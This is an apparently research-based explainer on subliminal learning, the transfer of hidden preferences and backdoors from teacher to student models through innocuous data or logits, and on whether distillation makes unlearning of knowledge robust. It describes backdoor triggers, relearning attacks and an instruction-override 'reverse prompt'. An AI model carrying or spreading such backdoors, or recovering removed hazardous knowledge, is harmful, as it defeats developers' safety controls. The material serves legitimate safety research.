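Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its liking for owls is $3a + b$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $a$ by 0.3 and $b$ by 0.1. The table shows the effect of training a student, with a step size of 0.1, to copy the teacher's new answer to one of three number prompts.

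| Answer to the prompt | Change in the teacher's answer | Student's step | Change in the student's liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + 2b | +0.5 | a +0.05, b +0.10 | +0.25 |
| a − 2b | +0.1 | a +0.01, b −0.02 | +0.01 |
| b − a | −0.2 | a +0.02, b −0.02 | +0.04 |

The student likes owls more in every case, even though none of the prompts is about owls. In a model with different starting weights, $a$ and $b$ could play different roles. If that model's liking for owls were $3a - 2b$, the step in the first row would reduce that liking by 0.05.

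The theorem gives the direction of the student's change but not its size. If the trait doesn't affect the teacher's answer to $x$, $J(x)d$ is zero and the student learns nothing about the trait. The theorem also covers only a single small step towards the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the owl experiment used sampled text, many steps and a teacher whose weights had not changed. Demonstrations with language models usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

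### Learning digits from noise

The theorem fits another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments more closely. They used a small image network with one logit for each of the ten digits and three auxiliary logits that had no assigned meaning. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes a version with two hidden layers of 256 units each.

The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits with its ten class logits. Its three auxiliary logits had no training target, but *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that they changed because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student started from the teacher's original random weights and learned to match only the auxiliary logits, on images of random noise.

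The student then classified more than half of real handwritten digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Before this test, it had seen no digits or class logits, whereas the student in the omitted-digit experiment had seen other digits and the teacher's probabilities for them.

Students whose starting weights differed from the teacher's didn't learn to classify this way. A student can use what it learned from noise only if its class logits already fit the teacher's hidden layers, which requires both networks to have started with the same weights.

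### Where the signal is and what the student learns

An early explanation of how this happens in language models was token entanglement, in which making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers, and vice versa. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* and found that the preference still reached students trained without the entangled numbers.

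The signal turned out to be in divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Excluding those positions from the training loss made the effect disappear. We would expect this if a student can learn about a trait only from answers that the trait changes. A filter would therefore have to compare several teachers, because each number looks ordinary on its own.

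Divergence tokens locate the signal but don't explain how numbers produce a liking for owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They calculate the teacher's vector as the average change that the system prompt makes to the activations $h$ on the number prompts $x$:

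$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

On this account, the vector for owls makes the model talk about owls and also accidentally changes the numbers it generates. The filter removes the mentions of owls but leaves the changes to the numbers. The student can reproduce those changes most easily by learning the vector, which also makes it like owls.

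Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, which prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding the vector to a model without the system prompt was enough to cause transfer. In the trained student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the new preference. Across 16 animals, students acquired the preferences that the teacher's vector could produce by itself. They didn't learn preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, whose vectors couldn't produce one.

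How strongly the teacher preferred each animal may instead explain that last result. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found that transfer was stronger when the vector worked better, but the association disappeared once they accounted for the teacher's preference. The experiments that removed or added the vector are therefore better evidence than the comparison between animals.

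A single vector also seems too simple to explain how a student learns a skill. *Beyond Owls* trained a vector directly on the letter-counting task and added it at one layer. The model with the vector reached 48.8% accuracy, while the best subliminal student reached 59.8%. On lists where the right answer was larger than any in the teacher's training, the student got 11.1% right and the model with the vector got none. One vector at one layer therefore can't account for everything the student learned, though several vectors at different layers might.

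*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds evidence that accidental connections carry the signal. It added random noise to a model's weights, which should create more accidental connections between numbers and animals, and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became substantially stronger with the noise.

### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

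Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank. The factor $\alpha$ scales the correction. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, but at rank 8 the two small matrices together have only 64,000. The low rank also limits the number of independent directions in which training can change the matrix.

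Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on this restriction. They found transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and very high ranks, and absent when they fine-tuned all the weights. If they were right, subliminal learning would matter little for distillation that trains the whole student.

Feng and colleagues showed that much of this pattern came from using the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the preference most strongly, and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. Training all the weights still had almost no effect with 25,800 lists, but it worked well with 500,000. Repeating lists did not make up for having fewer different ones. Higher-rank students that went through the same 10,000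 lists 40 times acquired less of the preference than those that went through 25,800 lists twice.

Their explanation is that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists, while low rank or more data favours a simpler solution, here a general preference for cats. They report results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so their figures show how large the effect can be rather than how large it usually is.

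Researchers also disagreed about the training algorithm. Blank and colleagues argued that subliminal learning in language models needs an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. But Feng and colleagues got the effect from plain gradient descent when they used 100,000 different lists, and Tang and colleagues got it while training all the weights of a small model. So neither LoRA nor this kind of optimiser is necessary, but both reduce the amount of data needed for the effect to appear.

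Nief and colleagues also found that the effect often depends on whether the system prompt is the same in training and testing. In one case, students trained to imitate a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. An auditor who tests a student under only one system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

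### Transfer between different models

Later work has weakened the claim that teacher and student must start from the same model. Tang and colleagues tested small open models, mainly Pythia, whose starting weights, training data order, size and architecture they could vary separately. Some published models that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers retrained two themselves.

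For each pairing, they counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median increase among those students only, so the typical effect across all students was smaller.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
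| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every kind of pairing produced more such students than chance would explain. With different weights, the effect was usually tiny, though one student's probability rose by 61 percentage points. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

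Part of the reason may be that the signal in Pythia was cruder than in the larger models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher wrote each number. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A different model can learn such frequencies as easily as the teacher's own model can. It is unclear why they should affect its favourite animal, but the models may have picked up similar associations between numbers and words from similar training text.

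Transfer between models looked much stronger with logits. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of them the student acquired more of it from a teacher based on a different model than from one based on its own. However, the data was connected with bears, because the researchers had removed animal words from the text but not from the teacher's probabilities. The preference could therefore leak in the same way as the hidden data centre in Cork. When they also removed the animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one, though a little still passed between copies of the same model.

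Phantom transfer is a similar case, in which preferences pass between model families through a teacher's filtered answers to ordinary instructions. Later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the answers, which people and language models could often identify by reading the answers. So the best-documented cases of strong transfer between families involve related content that a filter missed. Choosing a student from another family greatly reduces subliminal learning in the strict sense, but it offers little protection against content that a filter misses.

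### Benchmark knowledge and backdoors through four channels

Most of this research is about simple preferences. Mansurov and colleagues compared two traits that matter more in practice: knowledge of a benchmark's questions and a backdoor that makes the model refuse. They distilled each trait through 3,000 number lists and 3,000 ordinary instructions, using either the teacher's sampled text or its logits.

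The table shows the average change in four students from before to after distillation, in percentage points. GPQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice science tests. The last row is for a trigger made of the common words "name", "difference" and "many".

| | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Instructions, text | Instructions, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA accuracy | +3.2 | +1.9 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
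| ARC-Challenge accuracy | +2.4 | +1.9 | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| Refusals with the trigger | +0.4 | +4.3 | +0.4 | +56.8 |

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that benchmark knowledge passes through all four channels and that backdoors mostly need logits to pass. They add that whether a trait passes depends on its structure rather than on the data the student sees.

The evidence from GPQA is weak. The test has 198 questions, so a gain of three points is about six questions. At an accuracy of 27%, a single score has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, and the students began between 24% and 29%, so they may have known almost none of the answers. One student, Gemma-4B, answered one fewer question correctly after logit distillation on numbers.

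The effect is smaller still when measured against a control. Mansurov and colleagues distilled the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, from a teacher that hadn't trained on the benchmark. When the distillation data was numbers, this clean teacher raised the student's GPQA score by four questions. The benchmark teacher added only three more through text and two more through logits. When the data was instructions, it added ten through text and eight through logits, which is more convincing but still comes from single training runs.

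On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-0.6B scored 3.5 to 8.9 points higher with the benchmark teacher than with the clean one. The test has more than a thousand questions, so differences this large can't be explained by chance in which questions it includes, though scores also vary between training runs. The Gemma students gained nothing on average. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that they were already too good to improve. That is plausible for Gemma-4B, which scored 89.4% before distillation, slightly more than its teacher, but not for Gemma-2B, which was almost 11 points below the teacher and still didn't improve.

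The backdoor results are much clearer, since the refusals hardly passed through sampled text. But that finding holds only for the amount of data in the experiment. Judging by Feng and colleagues' results, training all the weights on 3,000 lists is unlikely to transmit even a liking for cats.

With far more data, a backdoor can pass through sampled numbers. *Beyond Owls* gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. After training on 4.5 million number lists, a student answered in French up to 17.0% of the time for women's names and never for men's. The behaviour first appeared after about 3.4 million examples. When a student trained on the teacher's logits instead, 90,000 lists were enough for it to answer in French an average of 23.5% of the time for women's names.

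Mansurov and colleagues' own results conflict with the claim that the data don't matter. Students distilled on logits refused 31% of triggered requests when the data were instructions and 10% when they were numbers. How much the data matter also seems to depend on the trigger. In Gemma-4B, the trigger made of common words worked 85.5% of the time after distillation on instructions and 2.0% after numbers, while the trigger "86465" worked 44.0% of the time after instructions and 35.0% after numbers. One run on one model can't establish a rule, but the numerical trigger survived distillation on numbers better than the word trigger did, as coverage predicts.

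It is also uncertain how specific the students' backdoors were, because some students may have learned to refuse any request that looked odd. The common-word trigger left many prompts ungrammatical, and some students explained their refusals by calling the trigger a typing error or an invalid word. Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered prompts with clean ones but not with prompts containing other misplaced words.

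### Starting weights and the size of the student

In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, student models the same size as the teacher acquired more of the backdoor than smaller ones did. These are the refusal rates, in per cent, after logit distillation on instructions.

| Student | Teacher | Common-word trigger | Average of three rare triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 69.0 | 14.7 |
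| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 19.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-4B | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-2B | Gemma-4B | 56.5 | 22.2 |

Either size or starting weights could explain why the smaller students inherited less. The larger students started from the same weights as their teachers, which the smaller ones couldn't do. Training a student of the teacher's size from different starting weights would separate the two explanations, but Mansurov and colleagues didn't do this.

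Tang and colleagues' experiments with logits give some support to the idea that model size matters. Their smallest Pythia model passed its preference on to every larger model they tried, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. Shared starting weights gave no consistent advantage in those experiments, although much of the preference probably passed through the animal names.

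All of these students had learned language before distillation began. A student with fresh weights has not, but Tang and colleagues' tests on partly trained models suggest that this difference matters only early in training. Teachers passed almost no preference to a Pythia model trained for 2,000 of its 143,000 steps, but did pass preferences to one trained for 4,000. A fresh student may therefore become receptive as distillation teaches it language. It still won't share the teacher's weights, so it should be much less open to subliminal learning, but it can learn from any related answers that remain in the data.

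## Does distilling an unlearned model into fresh weights make the removal last?

A student with fresh weights can still learn an unwanted capability from the teacher's answers, so Lee and colleagues use a teacher that has already gone through unlearning. The unlearning only has to change the teacher's outputs, because the student never receives the teacher's weights or any knowledge still hidden in them.

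### Three ways to change the teacher's answers

Lee and colleagues tried three unlearning methods. Each minimises the sum of a forget term, which degrades the model's behaviour on the forget set, and a retain term, which preserves its behaviour on the retain set.

Gradient difference uses the ordinary training loss for both, with a minus sign in front of the forget term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GradDiff}} = -L_{\mathrm{forget}} + L_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

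Here $L_{\mathrm{forget}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{retain}}$ are the average losses per token on the two sets. The forget term has no lower limit, so when the forget set is Korean text, longer training keeps pushing the probability of each correct Korean token towards zero.

Maximising entropy (MaxEnt) gives the model a definite target on the forget set, which is to make every token equally likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MaxEnt}} = L_{\mathrm{uniform}} + L_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

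Here $L_{\mathrm{uniform}}$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token distribution and a uniform one. It is zero when the model gives every possible next token the same probability.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations $h$ instead of its outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \|h(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2$$

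On forget-set text $x_f$, the first term pulls the activations towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by $c$. On retain-set text $x_r$, the second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations close to the original model's activations $h_0$. RMU doesn't specify a target output for the forget set. It assumes that scrambled activations will lead to useless answers.

The table shows the loss on each language after unlearning, as a range over the eight learning rates that Lee and colleagues tried for each method. A higher loss means worse predictions.

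| | English (retain) | Korean (forget) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| Gradient difference | 4.99–5.08 | 30.6–35.1 |
| MaxEnt | 4.94–4.99 | 11.3–12.4 |
| RMU | 5.46–9.85 | 7.3–11.3 |

The models' vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a loss of ln 256,000, or 12.45. MaxEnt brought the Korean loss very close to this and hardly affected the English. Gradient difference raised the Korean loss to 35, which is much worse than guessing and corresponds to a probability of about one in a thousand trillion for the right token. RMU did the most damage to English but still left the Korean predictions better than chance.

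In a second setting, where the models learned arithmetic, unlearning with gradient difference or MaxEnt ran for only ten training steps, compared with 1,000 to train the model. A small change in the learning rate could also greatly change the result. Gradient difference left 83% accuracy on multiplication and division at a learning rate of 0.000007, but 1.5% at 0.000008.

### Matching an oracle almost exactly

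Many unlearning methods aim for a model that answers as if it had never seen the forget set. To test whether fully achieving this would make the removal last, Lee and colleagues trained a model directly on the answers of an oracle model.

They trained all the models from scratch, so they knew what each had learned. In the language setting, they trained a 100-million-parameter network on about two billion tokens, half English and half Korean. They trained the oracle, which had the same design, on one billion tokens of English.

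The arithmetic networks had 300 million parameters and trained on about 100 million tokens, a mix of English text and arithmetic problems. Some problems were equations and others were short stories about sharing marbles or cookies. One network learned all four operations, while its oracle learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text replacing the multiplication and division problems.

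The network with both skills then trained as a student to match the oracle's whole probability distribution. The distillation data covered both sets, so in the language setting the student also learned to respond to Korean text as a model without Korean would. A second student had the same training but started from fresh weights. Both students' divergence from the oracle fell to almost zero.

For the relearning attack, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the oracle and both students for 500 steps, on about eight million tokens of Korean or two million tokens of multiplication and division mixed with English. They repeated the attack at ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001 and tested the models every five steps. At each test they used the result from the learning rate that had recovered the most, since a real attacker could also try several.

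The student that had started with both skills relearned the forget set much faster than the oracle, while the student with fresh weights relearned it at about the same speed as the oracle. The same pattern appeared at every learning rate, in both language and arithmetic. Before the attack, the models' answers on these texts were almost indistinguishable.

The attack used eight million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text in the original training, but it was strong enough to teach new skills. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers said that even the arithmetic oracle reached 50% accuracy on the forget set. This was probably easier because multiplication used only whole numbers from 1 to 20, which left 400 products to learn. The comparison with the oracle therefore matters more than the accuracy itself.

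### Why equal outputs can hide different weights

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose $u$ is how strongly a hidden unit responds to Korean grammar, and $v$ is how much that unit affects the output. The model's skill is the product $uv$, where 0 means no Korean and 1 means full skill. An attacker trains the model towards 1 by reducing the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-uv)^2$. With a step size of 0.1, each step changes the weights by

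$$\Delta u = 0.1\,(1-uv)\,v, \qquad \Delta v = 0.1\,(1-uv)\,u$$

Suppose unlearning has disconnected the hidden unit in one model but left the unit itself intact. A second model has small random weights.

| | Starting u | Starting v | Skill before the attack | Skill after 10 steps | Steps to reach a skill of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 6 |
| Fresh weights | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 48 |

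Both models have almost no skill before the attack. The first step raises $v$ by 0.1 in the suppressed model but by only 0.001 in the fresh one, because the change in $v$ is proportional to $u$. Training only has to reconnect a working unit in the suppressed model, while in the fresh one it also has to build the unit.

Training the suppressed model to match an oracle wouldn't fix this. Both models have a skill of 0, so there is no error to correct. Even with a small error, the correction to $u$ would be proportional to $v$ and would vanish as $v$ approached zero.

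*From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, reports a case where image classifiers had about 50% accuracy on particular training examples after unlearning them. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised this to nearly 100%. The retain set includes none of the forgotten examples, so the fine-tuning could hardly have taught the classifiers those examples' labels. Most of the recovered accuracy must have come from information still in the weights.

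A later essay by one of Lee's team, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, gives a similar explanation for large networks. It argues that a network doesn't store a capability in a separate part, because training builds whatever structure helps prediction, and one structure can support many behaviours. Unlearning changes the weights very little and leaves that structure in place. Fine-tuning then reconnects it, because that is the easiest change to make. The essay describes this as an intuition without a formal proof.

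The essay also draws the stronger conclusion that lasting unlearning of an already trained network may be impossible without a lot of compute. The oracle experiment supports this for methods that train only on outputs, since its match to the oracle's outputs was almost perfect and no such method could do much better. It is weaker evidence about methods that change the network's internal structure directly. A model treated with one such method, RMU, also relearned quickly, but a better method of the same kind might still work.

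### Unlearn-and-Distill

Developers normally don't have an oracle to copy. Unlearn-and-Distill replaces it with an unlearned model:

1. Apply gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU to the trained model. This is the teacher.
2. Give a network of the same design fresh weights. This is the student.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities on the original training data.

The distillation data still contains the forget domain. In the language setting, half of the data is Korean, and it doesn't need to be labeled as such. A MaxEnt teacher gives nearly equal probabilities to all 256,000 tokens on Korean text and makes its usual predictions on English text. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on both.

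This works only without the optional loss term for the true label, which for a language model is the actual next word. With that term, the student would learn Korean directly from the Korean half of the data. Lee and colleagues train the student only to minimize its divergence from the teacher, so the Korean words serve as inputs, not targets.

Lee and colleagues ran the same relearning attack on the unlearned teachers, their students, and the oracle. The student relearned the forget set more slowly than its teacher in both settings and with all three unlearning methods, and some students were nearly as slow as the oracle. This was true whether they averaged over the learning rates or took the most damaging one.

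The comparison is convincing because each student closely imitates the teacher's behaviour and has the same architecture. They differ mainly in that only the teacher's weights ever supported Korean or multiplication. The result also fits the oracle experiment, in which only the student with fresh weights resisted the attack.

These capabilities were easy to separate, though, and half of the language model's training data was in the forget domain. Hazardous biology is a small part of a normal training set and overlaps with ordinary biology, so a teacher's answers on harmless text are more likely to reveal some of it. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Lee and colleagues tested only attacks that fine-tune the model to relearn what was removed. Fine-tuning is usually considered the strongest way to recover unlearned knowledge, but they note that another attack might work better.

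Distilling into fresh weights also takes a lot of compute, since each student trained for as many steps as the original model. Lee and colleagues' other method, UNDO, uses less compute by starting the student from a partly damaged copy of the teacher's weights.

### When the teacher still knows too much

Even the student of the RMU teacher on arithmetic, the easiest of the three to retrain, resisted relearning better than its teacher did.

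Before distillation, the RMU teacher was worse than the MaxEnt teacher at both retaining addition and subtraction and forgetting multiplication and division. It got 62% of addition and subtraction problems right and 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, while the MaxEnt teacher scored about 80% and 1.3%. The original model had scored about 87% on both. Lee and colleagues conclude that the student's resistance to relearning can depend on how well the teacher balances forgetting and retaining.

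A teacher with 6.8% accuracy can pass on more than that figure suggests, because the student also learns from the teacher's less likely answers. Suppose the problem is 36 ÷ 9, and the teacher gives a probability of 30% to "6", 20% to "4" and small amounts to everything else. The teacher gets the problem wrong, but a student that matches these probabilities still learns that 4 is one of the two most likely answers. An attacker then needs to change the student only slightly to make 4 its top answer.

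MaxEnt addresses this directly by training the output probabilities to be equal. RMU instead scrambles activations in some layers, and the later layers turn them into an answer. If the scrambling is incomplete, some information about the right answer can remain in the probabilities, as may have happened with the teacher that had unlearned tree stories.

The experiment doesn't show whether the problem was RMU or weak unlearning, because the RMU teacher differed from the MaxEnt teacher in both method and remaining accuracy. Lee and colleagues already have a model that could separate the two explanations, a MaxEnt teacher trained at a slightly lower learning rate. It kept 5.3% accuracy on multiplication and division, close to RMU's 6.8%, and 83% on addition and subtraction. If a student distilled from this weaker MaxEnt teacher still resisted relearning well, the method would matter more than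 the remaining accuracy.

The poor retain accuracy is harder to connect with relearning, because being bad at addition shouldn't make multiplication easier for a student to learn. Low accuracy on both sets may only mean that RMU separated the two skills badly.

Lee and colleagues kept the distillation temperature at 1 throughout. One of them suggested that a different value might make distillation faster, but it might also make the student less safe. After unlearning with gradient difference, Korean tokens have such small probabilities that the differences between them have little effect on a student trained at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature would enlarge those differences, as it did for the student that learned to recognise 3s without seeing one. If the differences still contain some information about Korean, the student could learn from it. These experiments didn't test this,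 so a developer who raises the temperature should repeat the relearning attack.

### Distilling a refusal into the same weights

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses a teacher that takes much less compute to create. The teacher is the original model with an instruction before each question, for example to answer "as if you never knew about" the Harry Potter books. The instruction makes the model refuse or claim ignorance, but it doesn't change the weights, so anyone who can remove or override it gets the old answers back.

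DUET trains the model to behave this way without the instruction. The student starts as a copy of the original model. For each question, DUET takes the 1,000 tokens with the highest logits at the first position of the instructed teacher's answer, and trains the uninstructed student to produce the same logits for them. DUET trains only on this first position because the first token often determines what follows. For example, an answer that begins with "Unfortunately" is likely to become a refusal.

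The Harry Potter experiment used 100 questions about the books and 100 unrelated ones, about 2,200 tokens in all. Zhong and colleagues scored the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0 to 100. DUET reduced the overlap from 40.0 to 6.0 on 500 questions about the books. The overlap on general questions also fell, from 84.3 to 78.3, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed at 61.5%.

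They also trained a model on written refusals to the Harry Potter questions, but this only reduced the overlap to 37.8. Similarly, backdoors often transfer through a teacher's logits when its written answers transmit almost nothing. More training on the refusals might have narrowed the gap, though.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the change lasts by using a reverse prompt, which tells the model to ignore any earlier instructions. The table shows how much the model's answers overlap with the correct Harry Potter answers, so a lower number means better unlearning.

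| | Ordinary question | With the reverse prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| Original model with the instruction | 4.5 | 37.6 |
| DUET student | 6.0 | 7.3 |

The reverse prompt restored nearly all of the instructed model's answers and hardly affected the student. This helps a company that lets people prompt its model but keeps the weights private. The result doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, though, because the student has no instruction to ignore.

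Testing for removal requires a relearning attack, which Zhong and colleagues didn't run. Lee and colleagues' oracle experiment suggests that DUET would do badly against this attack, because its student, like the one in that experiment, starts from weights that contain the knowledge and learns only to give different answers. DUET changes even less, because it trains only the first token. Deeb and Roger's test would suit this case well. It would involve fine-tuning the student on some facts from the books and checking whether others return.

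Another of Zhong and colleagues' tests suggests that much of the knowledge remains. They rewrote 100 Harry Potter questions as requests for help with academic research or fan fiction, asked each one ten times, and had a language model judge whether the answers revealed the information. The DUET student revealed it 35.6% of the time. The three other unlearning methods did slightly worse, at 37.5% to 43.9%. Rewording a question can't give a model knowledge it lacks, so most of these successes probably came from knowledge in the weights. Some may have been guesses or mistakes by the judge, and running the same test on a model never trained on the books would show how many.

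DUET's results on hazardous knowledge call for similar caution. They come from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In a model with seven billion parameters, DUET reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 29.4% on the biology questions and from 43.7% to 26.6% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The cybersecurity score may not show that the knowledge was removed, because the teacher in that test was instructed to refuse every question about computer security, and a model that has learned to refuse can score near chance even if it knows the answers.

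DUET does support Lee and colleagues' point about the quality of the teacher. Zhong and colleagues replaced the instructed teacher with one that had gone through gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the retain term. That teacher no longer gave useful answers to anything. Its student kept more of the Harry Potter knowledge than the usual DUET student (an overlap of 19.5 instead of about 5) and did much worse on general questions (42.9 instead of 78.3). A teacher can therefore be a bad choice if its unlearning went either too far or not far enough.

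An instructed teacher could also train a student with fresh weights, which would combine DUET's low-compute unlearning with Lee and colleagues' safer starting point. But a fresh student has to learn from ordinary text, most of which isn't in the form of questions. One researcher discussing Lee and colleagues' work pointed out that a refusal often affects only the first few tokens of an answer. An instructed teacher given the middle of a Harry Potter chapter may predict the next word correctly, and the student would learn the book from it. Zhong and colleagues wrote a separate instruction for continuing passages of text. A student trained with it had an overlap of 1.6 on Harry Potter passages, compared with 7.1 for one trained on questions, so the teacher's instruction would have to suit the kind of text in the distillation data.

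## How much of the network must be retrained?

A student with randomly initialized weights resists relearning the hidden capability, but it has to learn everything else again. A student that starts as a copy of its teacher avoids this retraining but keeps the hidden capability. Lee and colleagues designed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) as a compromise. It damages the copied weights by an adjustable amount and then repairs them by distillation, so a developer can choose how much compute to use to make the student more resistant.

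### Damaging a copy of the teacher

UNDO has three steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the trained model. The result is the teacher. Lee and colleagues mostly used MaxEnt.
2. Copy the teacher, then shrink the copy's weights and add random noise to them. This damaged copy is the student.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the original training data once.

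The formula for the second step is

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the teacher's weights and $N$ is a set of random numbers like those used to initialise a new network. $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and controls the overall damage, while $\beta$ scales the noise. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1 it has random weights.

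Suppose one of the teacher's weights is 0.08 and the random number for it is −0.05. Lee and colleagues usually set $\beta$ to 0.1.

| | Teacher's part | Noise | Student's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 0.064 | −0.001 | 0.063 |
| α = 0.8, β = 0.1 | 0.016 | −0.004 | 0.012 |
| α = 1, β = 1 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With so little noise, most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, which can be enough to disable a language model. The model computes how much each word should draw on earlier words by multiplying the results of two weight matrices. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the weights in each matrix shrink to 40% of their original values, so the product falls to 16%. When Lee and colleagues varied both settings, $\alpha$ had much more effect than $\beta$ on resistance to relearning and on how much distillation was needed to repair the model. They also found that adding the noise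 all at once took less distillation than adding it in several rounds for the same gain in resistance, though they didn't test this thoroughly.

The earlier example with two weights suggests why partial damage could give partial protection. Unlearning had set a Korean grammar unit's effect on the output, $v$, to 0 but had left its response, $u$, at 1. Without noise, UNDO shrinks $u$ to $1-\alpha$. Distillation doesn't restore $u$, because the output still has no error to correct. The table shows how long the same relearning attack then takes.

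| | Starting u | Steps to reach a skill of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 1 | 6 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.8 | 9 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.4 | 17 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.2 | 24 |
| Fresh weights | 0.01 | 48 |

A real network is less convenient. If the unit also helps with English, distillation will partly rebuild it.

### What the compute buys

Lee and colleagues measure robustness on a scale between two reference models, the unlearned teacher and a model trained from scratch on filtered data (the oracle):

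$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

$P$ is a model's performance on the forget set after a relearning attack. If the attack brought the Korean loss down to 4 in the unlearned model, 6 in the filtered one and 5 in the UNDO student, the student's robustness would be 0.5. Compute is measured as the number of distillation steps divided by the number needed to train the filtered model.

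The experiment covered eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, using the same small language and arithmetic models as before. For language, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean. For arithmetic, the gains became meaningful only from about $\alpha = 0.55$, possibly because multiplication and addition share more of the network's computation than Korean and English do. Repairing the student's addition would then also repair part of what an attacker needs to relearn multiplication. This is a guess, since the two settings also used models of different sizes.

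At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of the filtered model with 60–80% of the compute. The real saving may be smaller, because the teacher as well as the student has to process the text in each distillation step. As a rule of thumb, an ordinary training step takes about three times as much compute as running the model, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third. On that estimate, 60–80% of the steps would take 80–107% of the compute, unless the developer had stored the teacher's outputs beforehand. The developer would still have less data to label, because the unlearning step needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data.

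UNDO did clearly better than the other methods that Lee and colleagues tried on these small models. At $\alpha = 0.6$, it kept the best balance between retained and relearned skills against attacks of 40 and 500 steps. Two of the other methods resisted a short attack to some extent but deteriorated badly under longer ones: sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights at which small changes hardly affect the outputs, and RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's internal representation of the forget set. A third, UNDIAL, uses distillation like UNDO but doesn't damage the weights first.

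### Is half the protection worth a third of the cost?

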